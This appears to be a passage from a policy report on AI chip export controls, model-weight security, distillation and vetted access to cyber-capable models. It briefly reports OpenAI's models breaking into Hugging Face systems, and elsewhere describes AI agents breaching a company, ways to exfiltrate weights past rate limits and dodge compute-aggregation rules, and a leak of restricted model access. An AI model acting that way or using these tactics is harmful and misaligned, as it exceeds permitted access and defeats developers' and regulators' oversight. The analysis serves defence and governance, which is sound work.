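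By then the case had become a scandal. News organisations had reported that Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, and that US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November and returned soon afterwards. Megaspeed responded that it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report.

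In written testimony, Jensen Huang (2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) said he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He also said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information or believed she was a spy. He acknowledged to the senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025. A Justice Department official told Newsweek it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

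Nobody has publicly established how many chips Megaspeed received, how many went to China, or whether Nvidia knew. The word "diversion" also blurs the legal difference between shipping restricted chips to China without a licence, which was illegal throughout, and renting a Chinese company access to chips in Malaysia. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that US export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access before November 2026.

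### Cloud customers and the rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese developers had used that gap for years. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access itself. The bill has not become law. The new rule instead restricts remote access through controls on the chips. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

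The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Officials decide applications case by case.

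Under the rule, a data centre that bought its chips for European customers also needs a licence before it starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese one. Owners cannot avoid this by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the rule applies however small the server's share of American content, according to another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

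Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The US government is therefore threatening to withhold new chips, but it may have no practical way to switch off machines that a foreign company already owns.

A second part of the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. If this requirement had been in force in 2023, exporters would have needed a licence to ship to Megaspeed. The bureau can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. The bureau is taking comments until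 19 January 2027. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's control on exporting model weights.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 units. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, which cost roughly $24 million at the 2025 price.

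If a training run uses 40% of the capacity of 758 chips, they perform about 758 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. They would take about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, a little over a year, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which European regulators presume systemic risk. The table compares one data centre at the threshold with ten that one customer uses together, assuming that exchanging data between sites wastes no time.

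| Training run | One data centre | Ten data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's cap) | 38 days | 4 days |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 months | 15 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | just over a year | 38 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 52 years | 5 years |

A Chinese developer confined to one unlicensed data centre could not match the largest known training runs, but it could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 within months. It could also fine-tune existing models or run many copies of them.

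To stop companies from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition clearly fits a single operator with several connected buildings, but it is harder to apply when a customer rents just under the limit from ten unrelated operators and connects the sites with its own software. Each operator would see only its own part, so somebody would have to compare the operators' customer records to find the total.

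The rule makes chip exporters, data centres and foreign factories responsible for checking who owns or controls their customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted organisations and expects the proposed law on remote access to require similar customer checks.

Besides checking ownership, a provider would need to look at how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and whether they work on one job to detect a dangerous training run. It can do this without reading the customer's data. These usage checks matter more because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts for users of shops and social media. A customer could rent chips for recommendations and secretly train a language model on them. A provider that monitors how the chips exchange data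 might detect this from a sudden change.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to catch chips that leave the approved data centre. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away (5 milliseconds each way). A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. A slow answer is ambiguous, because network congestion also causes delay. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and it cannot detect remote use, such as a customer in Beijing using a chip in Malaysia.

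Nvidia has developed and deployed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help verify the identity and location of its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers would be among the first to refuse, so a voluntary system is most useful when sellers make it a condition of sale and investigate any failure to report.

Stronger controls would be built into the chip itself. A chip could run at full speed only while it held a recent, digitally signed permit, so its manufacturer or a government could disable it by declining to renew the permit. Other designs would limit how many chips can work together. Unlike an export licence, such controls would allow intervention after a sale. They are also the least ready, and Barnett and colleagues graded their readiness "low" in 2025.

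Congress is considering three measures that cover different parts of this chain. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill introduced in early December includes language from all three, but it is not yet law.

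| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; the less powerful H200 would remain subject to case-by-case licences |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on exporting any of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines to China |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them |

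The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose this requirement. The department could choose location checks by network signal or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a predictable visit. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Inspectors looking for missing chips should arrive at short notice, and they should check serial numbers because the owner could fill the racks with other machines.

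### Two aims that officials often merge

After the November rule came out, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help "protect America's lead in the AI race". The bureau cites dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Protecting a national lead and keeping catastrophe preventable sometimes, but not always, require the same controls.

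| Control | Keeping a national lead | Keeping catastrophe preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on equipment and chip production | Slow China's chip industry | Can keep production in a few known factories, but may push China to build a separate supply chain |
| Export licences aimed at China | Reduce Chinese developers' compute | Restrict some developers while leaving American ones free to train anything |
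| Limits on Chinese cloud customers | Close a way around export licences | Reveal some large training runs, but only by companies from listed countries |
| Checks on every large cloud customer | Help little beyond finding disguised Chinese customers | Could reveal large training runs by anyone |
| Location checks | Expose smuggling | Supply part of the inventory that a cap on training would need |

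A government whose only aim was to prevent catastrophe would put more effort into the last two rows of the table. It would also apply the same checks to American data centres, where companies have trained many of the most capable models. The November rule exempts US-headquartered companies from the licence requirement for the five added countries. This makes sense for protecting a US lead, but it means the government learns less about what those companies are training.

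The argument for slowing down combines the two aims. Rhodium Group describes the view, held by Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls, that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows as well. A larger American lead could then allow a longer delay. But American companies can also use a lead to expand, and no export control obliges them to use the time for safety. Chinese officials also have less reason to join a safety agreement if they think its purpose is to keep China behind.

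### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without export controls, so estimates focus on computing power, which is easier to count. Rhodium Group compared the installed computing power in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In Rhodium Group's first scenario, the US government makes deals that let Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the second, it enforces limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The lags in brackets, which Rhodium Group did not calculate, assume that effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration above. A ratio of R then corresponds to a lag of ln R / ln 9 years.

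| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chip production slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 (11 months) | 5 (9 months) | 3 (6 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 (14 months) | 17 (15 months) | 5 (9 months) |

This conversion is crude because it assumes that both countries have the same algorithms and that their compute grows at the same rate. It also uses each country's total compute, which is not the size of its largest training run. Still, it shows why a large advantage in chips can produce a modest lead in time. Doubling the ratio adds ln 2 / ln 9 years, or just under four months, and only about two months if AI progress doubles in speed. By 2030, the growth of Chinese production could matter as much as American policy, because strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth gives the same ratio as deals with slow Chinese growth.

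Some Chinese commentators agree that the controls have an effect. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". Xiang cited the high cost of large training clusters and a shortage of the most advanced lithography machines. He also thought that China could match or beat the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available. The article was published in Global Times, a state-run newspaper that has little reason to exaggerate the damage.

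Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the newspaper that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks. If so, the controls are better at limiting the largest training runs than at limiting the use of finished models.

### Objections to chip controls

Huang and others argue that tighter controls make China self-sufficient sooner. Chinese analysts say much the same. Ma Jihua, another telecom analyst, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed the move to domestic chips. Those shipments had already stopped by the end of November, although the licensing rule still permitted them. SMIC reported a monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers in September 2026, 10% more than a year earlier, but that total covers many kinds of chip, so it is weak evidence of how many AI chips SMIC can make.

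Supporters of controls can reply that selling chips to China would not end its effort to make its own, since, according to Rhodium Group, Beijing is trying to do without American chips anyway. If lithography remains the bottleneck for Chinese chipmaking, ending chip controls would give Chinese developers more compute now without making them permanently dependent on American chips. This reply is fairly strong if the aim is to keep a lead over the next few years.

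American chip controls are weaker if the aim is to prevent catastrophe over decades. Once China can make enough of its own advanced chips, American licences and location checks will no longer cover a large part of the world's supply. Only Chinese authorities could count those chips or stop a dangerous training run that used them. Governments that may want a joint cap on computing power therefore have a reason to negotiate while chip production is still concentrated.

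Controls also reduce companies' sales. Huang argues that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older chips, and that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology. A policy report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in third countries had used unilateral US controls to win Chinese customers. When this happens, the United States loses revenue and China still gets the equipment. The report recommends incentives for allied countries to adopt matching controls, which would prevent this. The loss from controls on AI chips may be smaller while the chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the blocked chips to other buyers.

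American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that legislation on remote access would probably limit innovation in the United States as well. Legitimate customers would have to document their ownership, and some might choose a foreign provider to avoid the paperwork. A government could spare most users by requiring checks only above a high threshold such as 758 H100s, since few university groups or small companies rent that many at once.

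China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the remote-access rule, accusing it of interfering in normal trade with other countries and disrupting the global supply chain. Part of this complaint is about US control over other countries' trade. A Malaysian data centre, for example, now needs US permission to serve a Chinese customer with chips it has already bought. The controls were not originally aimed at the five added countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting one other senior official.

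Controls built into chips would extend that power. Whoever kept a register of chip locations would know where companies and foreign governments do their computing. A system that recorded workloads could expose trade secrets or the work of journalists and dissidents. A government able to disable chips remotely could do so in a trade dispute or against a political opponent, and a hacker who obtained the signing keys could shut down hospitals as well as AI laboratories. Buyers worried about these risks would turn to chips without such controls, most likely Chinese ones.

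These dangers depend heavily on the design. A check that confirms only that a chip is still in its approved country reveals little, and an independent body could hold the records. Permits that can disable a chip are much more dangerous, and would need at least a court order, a right of appeal and a way to keep essential services running. Legislators could allow location checks but forbid disabling permits, limit either to chips for large data centres, and make the powers expire. A later government could still repeal those limits once the hardware was in place, which is a good reason not to build a remote off switch into every chip just to catch smugglers.

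Political influence can also weaken controls. If reports about the paused Megaspeed investigation are right, a company's lawyer helped delay enforcement against one of its chip customers. Publishing the reasons for licensing decisions and recording who lobbied for them would make both favours and punishments easier to notice.

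## Protecting model weights from theft and imitation

Chip controls do little about a model that already exists, since a thief needs only enough chips to run it. The study that introduced the five security levels (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

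Once model weights are stolen, the developer can no longer withdraw access or keep safeguards in place, so most intervention must come from outsiders such as DNA suppliers.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Deleting stolen weights cannot reliably undo a theft, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Rival states cannot rely on deletion for the same reason. An inspector can check a known drive by filling it with random data, which leaves no room for a hidden file, and reading the data back. But this does not rule out copies on other drives. Searching for the weights by their digital fingerprint is also unreliable, because encrypting or even slightly fine-tuning them changes the fingerprint.

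Checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that developers save during training, add to the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that each checkpoint is also "a portable copy of the model" and finds that existing standards do not adequately cover access to them. A developer without a full list of its checkpoints cannot say how many copies existed even before a theft, so security has to prevent copies from leaving in the first place.

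### RAND's five levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking outdated software to bribery and military takeover. It interviewed 32 experts and used their judgements to score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection needed against one of these classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack whatever looks easy |
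| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion |

The evidence for the upper levels is weaker. The experts largely agreed about what less capable attackers could do, but agreed much less about what states could do. Many of those with national security experience said that most major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND warns that its scores may be too low for this reason. The scores also date from 2024 and describe human attackers. AI agents can now do some of the work of a skilled team, so an amateur may be more dangerous than the scale indicates.

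### The main defences

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk in May 2025, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Moving every copy into a few data centres gives the security team fewer places to guard.

Most researchers also don't need direct access to the weights. They want to question a model or measure something inside it, and the developer can let them do this through an interface that returns results but never the weights themselves. For the few operations that do touch the weights, the developer can require two people to approve each one, so that a thief would have to recruit both.

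Air-gapping a network, which means keeping it disconnected from the internet, removes the easiest route for taking weights out. Attackers can still get in by other means, such as infected equipment from a supplier, so RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack methods.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights even if the intruder is already inside the network. Sending out one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second. Hardware has to enforce the limit, since an intruder could change a software setting.

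The value of those 93 days depends on how soon someone notices the theft. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the alert that prompted a response came eight days after they first ran commands there. In eight days, a one-megabit link carries about 86 gigabytes, less than 9% of the file, while a one-gigabit link carries about 86 terabytes, many times its size.

A thief can cut the 93 days to 23 by storing each number in the weights with a quarter as many bits, though this makes the model somewhat worse. If the developer keeps copies of the model at ten sites, each with its own one-megabit link, the thief can take a different tenth from each and have the full file in nine days. The developer therefore has to limit the total traffic from all its sites. A thief who kept the theft to 1% of the traffic on one such link to avoid detection would need 25 years to copy the full file.

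The limit also restricts legitimate use. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens of plain text a second. If each answer streams at 50 tokens a second, the connection can serve about 600 users at a time. This may be enough for a research group but is far too little for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Weights also need protection while the model is running. A computer normally decrypts the weights when it loads them, because the processor has to work on the actual numbers. In confidential computing, the AI chip holds the decryption key, decrypts the weights only in its own protected memory, and encrypts any data it sends out. An attacker who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. Before receiving the weights, the chip sends a signed message proving that it is genuine and runs approved software.

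Current chips don't fully achieve this. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the server's main processor, and chipmakers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data through a sequence of approved operations that are each harmless alone.

### A standard for the highest level

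In March 2026, the nonprofit SL5 Task Force published a preliminary draft of the SL5 standard, an attempt to turn RAND's top security level into instructions. The draft has 43 controls in ten families and builds on a security catalogue that US agencies already use. Staff of several AI companies helped develop it, though Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not imply endorsement.

The "weight enclave" at its centre is an isolated network inside a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code may run there, so researchers cannot simply type commands at a machine that holds the weights. The surrounding rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings. They are also shielded against radio signals, because spies can reconstruct data from the faint emissions of electronic equipment. Two authorised people must always be present. Transfers above the data limit must travel on encrypted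 drives.

The draft covers only measures with long lead times. A company cannot easily add shielding to a finished data centre, and a chip's security features must be in the design before production starts. Vetting and building a team to do it also take time. A developer that starts planning only after it has trained a dangerous model will therefore be years late. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

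The standard conflicts with how AI companies work. It allows nothing on the network that the public can reach, so a company could not sell an SL5-protected model through an ordinary online service. Training one model across several sites may be impossible if the sites have to exchange drives. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a company's own certification of its buildings means much. They also say that nobody can reliably detect malicious content hidden in the training data that developers bring in.

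Vetting raises a different objection. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and people in the higher ones must report foreign contacts and travel, accept close monitoring, and follow restrictions after they leave. Companies would be running something like a government clearance system without a government's investigative powers or appeals process. Such a system could discourage whistleblowers, and it would burden foreign-born researchers most, on whom the industry depends. Legal protection for staff who contact regulators or the courts would reduce the risk to whistleblowing. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is strong enough and suggest that governments may have to help.

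### Where the laboratories stand

Companies do not publish a verified security level, so outsiders rely on estimates. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart, who helps lead the task force, guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. This is one informed person's impression from 18 months ago. In the same month as the talk, Anthropic narrowed its own standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, who are among the threats SL3 should stop.

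The evidence about the top level, SL5, is firmer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and predicts that automated AI research will arrive before SL5 is reached. An essay published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined major state. Both organisations are arguing for more investment, but no developer has publicly contradicted these claims.

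Timing makes the gap more serious. The SL5 standard is mainly for developers close to fully automating AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. It recommends that the industry have roughly SL4 security at that threshold. The target date for SL5 is more than a year away.

Two cases in October 2026 show how attackers can get close to an AI company without accessing its weights. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested a company engineer nine days later. According to the criminal complaint, cameras had recorded him about six times near the room, which he was not authorized to use, and he had repeatedly searched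 for information about meeting rooms and their calendars. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

In the other case, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through software from outside suppliers and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic replied that the intrusion was limited and exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside testers, which Cathedral disputes.

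Neither case is known to have exposed weights, and the Anthropic case is mild evidence that the company keeps its weights apart from its office software. But salary records and private messages would help a spy choose whom to bribe or impersonate. The short time also matters, because exploiting a supplier's weakness once took a patient specialist and may now take only a day of computing.

### Who could require better security

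IFP argues that companies will underinvest in security because they would bear only part of the harm from a stolen model, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. It wants the US government to build highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. A cheaper step would be to make security a legal condition of something developers want, as European law already does for access to the European market.

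The United States has just removed one possible basis for such a condition. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification, 4E091, for certain model weights, and the November 2026 rule on chips formally deleted it, according to Morrison Foerster. The immediate effect is small, because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and thieves would ignore a licence requirement anyway. But a licence could have required a company to reach a given security level before it stored its best model in a foreign data centre. Officials who want that power would now have to write a new rule.

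### Research ideas leak more easily

A rival that cannot steal a model may still learn how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to cover the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. An important idea may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The one-megabit-per-second link that would take 93 days to transfer a terabyte would transfer a ten-kilobyte file in less than a tenth of a second.

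Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so a year of progress in methods had about the same effect as nearly tripling the number of chips. According to the Rhodium Group figures in the previous section, strict enforcement of chip controls would raise the American advantage in compute in 2027 from 7-fold to 12-fold, a factor of about 1.7. At that rate of progress, a leak of about six months of new methods would roughly cancel the gain, if Chinese developers did not already know the methods and could apply them immediately.

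Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such ideas and define five levels of protection, matching those for weights. Participants in their study rated human weaknesses as highly exploitable by every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can innocently give away an idea by talking at a party or a conference. The recorder at OpenAI could have helped someone steal ideas, but not copy weights.

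The central defence is compartmentalisation, in which each researcher knows only part of the work. The lower levels require little more than ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of documents and a programme to detect insider threats. At the two highest levels, companies would restrict researchers' travel and communications, and might need help from the government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which ideas warrant this protection. A company could reasonably guard its weights at the fourth level and its ideas only at the second.

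Compartmentalizing research harms safety as well as productivity. Researchers who cannot see their colleagues' work are less likely to notice that it is dangerous, and outside evaluators depend on the information that a company would restrict. Such secrecy already led to the redaction of most of the best evidence in METR's review of Anthropic. It seems better to protect a short list of methods that would greatly speed up a rival, and give evaluators access to them under confidentiality rules, than to make all research secret.

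### Imitation through the front door

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. No file leaves the victim's data centre. RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods, but most of the defences above do not affect it, because the answers are what the company sells. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, which would pass through even a one-megabit-per-second link in nine hours. At RAND's 2024 estimate, they would cost less than $5,000 to generate.

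On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers everywhere do use it, often on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

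It is unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government has an interest in blaming copying, and the developers in crediting their own research. Only the accused companies could test this properly, by training the same model with and without answers from American models. Distillation seems more likely to be one of several factors, because these companies also have capable researchers and, as the Megaspeed case suggests, ways to obtain or rent American chips.

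Developers can make distillation harder by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which teaches an imitator more than the final answer does, but this also makes it harder for honest users to check the model's work. They can also verify who large customers are, limit how much each account may request, and look for groups of accounts that send systematic questions across many subjects. However, a determined imitator will spread its requests over thousands of accounts or buy access through resellers, and some legitimate businesses send similar traffic. Developers would find these groups of accounts sooner if they shared what they detected, since an imitator banned by one company can move to the next.

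Refusals also limit what an imitator can copy. If the original model will not answer questions about making a pathogen, the imitator cannot collect those answers, although it can still copy general skill in reasoning and programming. The imitator also decides what its own model will refuse. Once the developer discovers the copying, it can close the accounts to stop further collection, but it cannot control a model already trained on the collected answers. The surest protection is to withhold the strongest models from the general public, as Anthropic has done with its newest ones, although this also denies access to the many people who would use them well.

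## Giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users

A developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights secure still has to decide who may use the model. It can let nobody use it, limit it to its own staff, give access to outsiders it has vetted, or open it to the public and refuse dangerous requests. In each case the model stays on machines where the developer can intervene.

A developer can also combine these choices. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The main safeguard, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. When they block a request, a weaker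 model answers it instead. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still gets nothing dangerous.

This safety margin inconveniences many honest users because attackers are rare. Suppose that one security request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. The classifier would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one. Security professionals would be the worst affected, since looking for a flaw to repair is much like looking for one to exploit. Restricted access avoids this problem by considering who is asking as well as what they ask.

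### How vetted access works

Anthropic has offered three levels of access to security professionals since 6 October 2026. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised simulated attacks; writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
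| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence, besides identity | A description of the work | Accreditation, certified testers or redacted test reports | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in each review |

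Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to their security measures. For the upper two tiers, these measures include background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. An administrator then assigns the access to particular staff. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

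Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. Work for clients needs a second approval, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output, which keeps an approved firm from reselling access. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things, and keeps the biology safeguards on. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* mentions a separate verification programme for life scientists.

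Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, and may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some organisations are exempt from data retention for internal use. If one of their employees misused the model, Anthropic would have much less data to investigate.

The lowest tier is also fairly easy to enter. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon under an earlier version of the programme. A criminal with a real passport and a plausible job might pass such a check. The check would still deter some people, because it would link their names to whatever they did.

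### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

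The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these abilities independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version took over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

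These tests probably overstate what the model could do to a well-defended company. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It succeeded in only three of ten attempts, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. However, AISI limited how much computation each attempt could use, and the model was still improving at that limit, so more computation might have raised its success rate. The results are good evidence that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself. This justifies caution, because many schools and hospitals have networks like that.

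Access control for Mythos Preview failed on the day the model was announced, when members of a private online forum began using it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located from leaked information about the company's past practices. They still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later, but had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

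A security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and concluded that China must have it too. The claim about China is a guess, but the number of people with access explains why a leak was likely and makes the user limits introduced in October look sensible. Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members to Specialized Access, where 200 organisations with 25 users each could have at most 5,000 users in total. But user limits do not solve the problem of contractors. A monitor that looks only for attacks would also miss an intruder who makes harmless requests, so the developer also has to check that the right people are using each account from the expected places.

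OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It vets security researchers and organisations and gives those it approves a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic at first invited its Mythos partners, while OpenAI already let individual researchers apply. The two programmes have looked much more alike since October, when Anthropic began taking individual applications for its lowest tier.

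### What defenders did with the time

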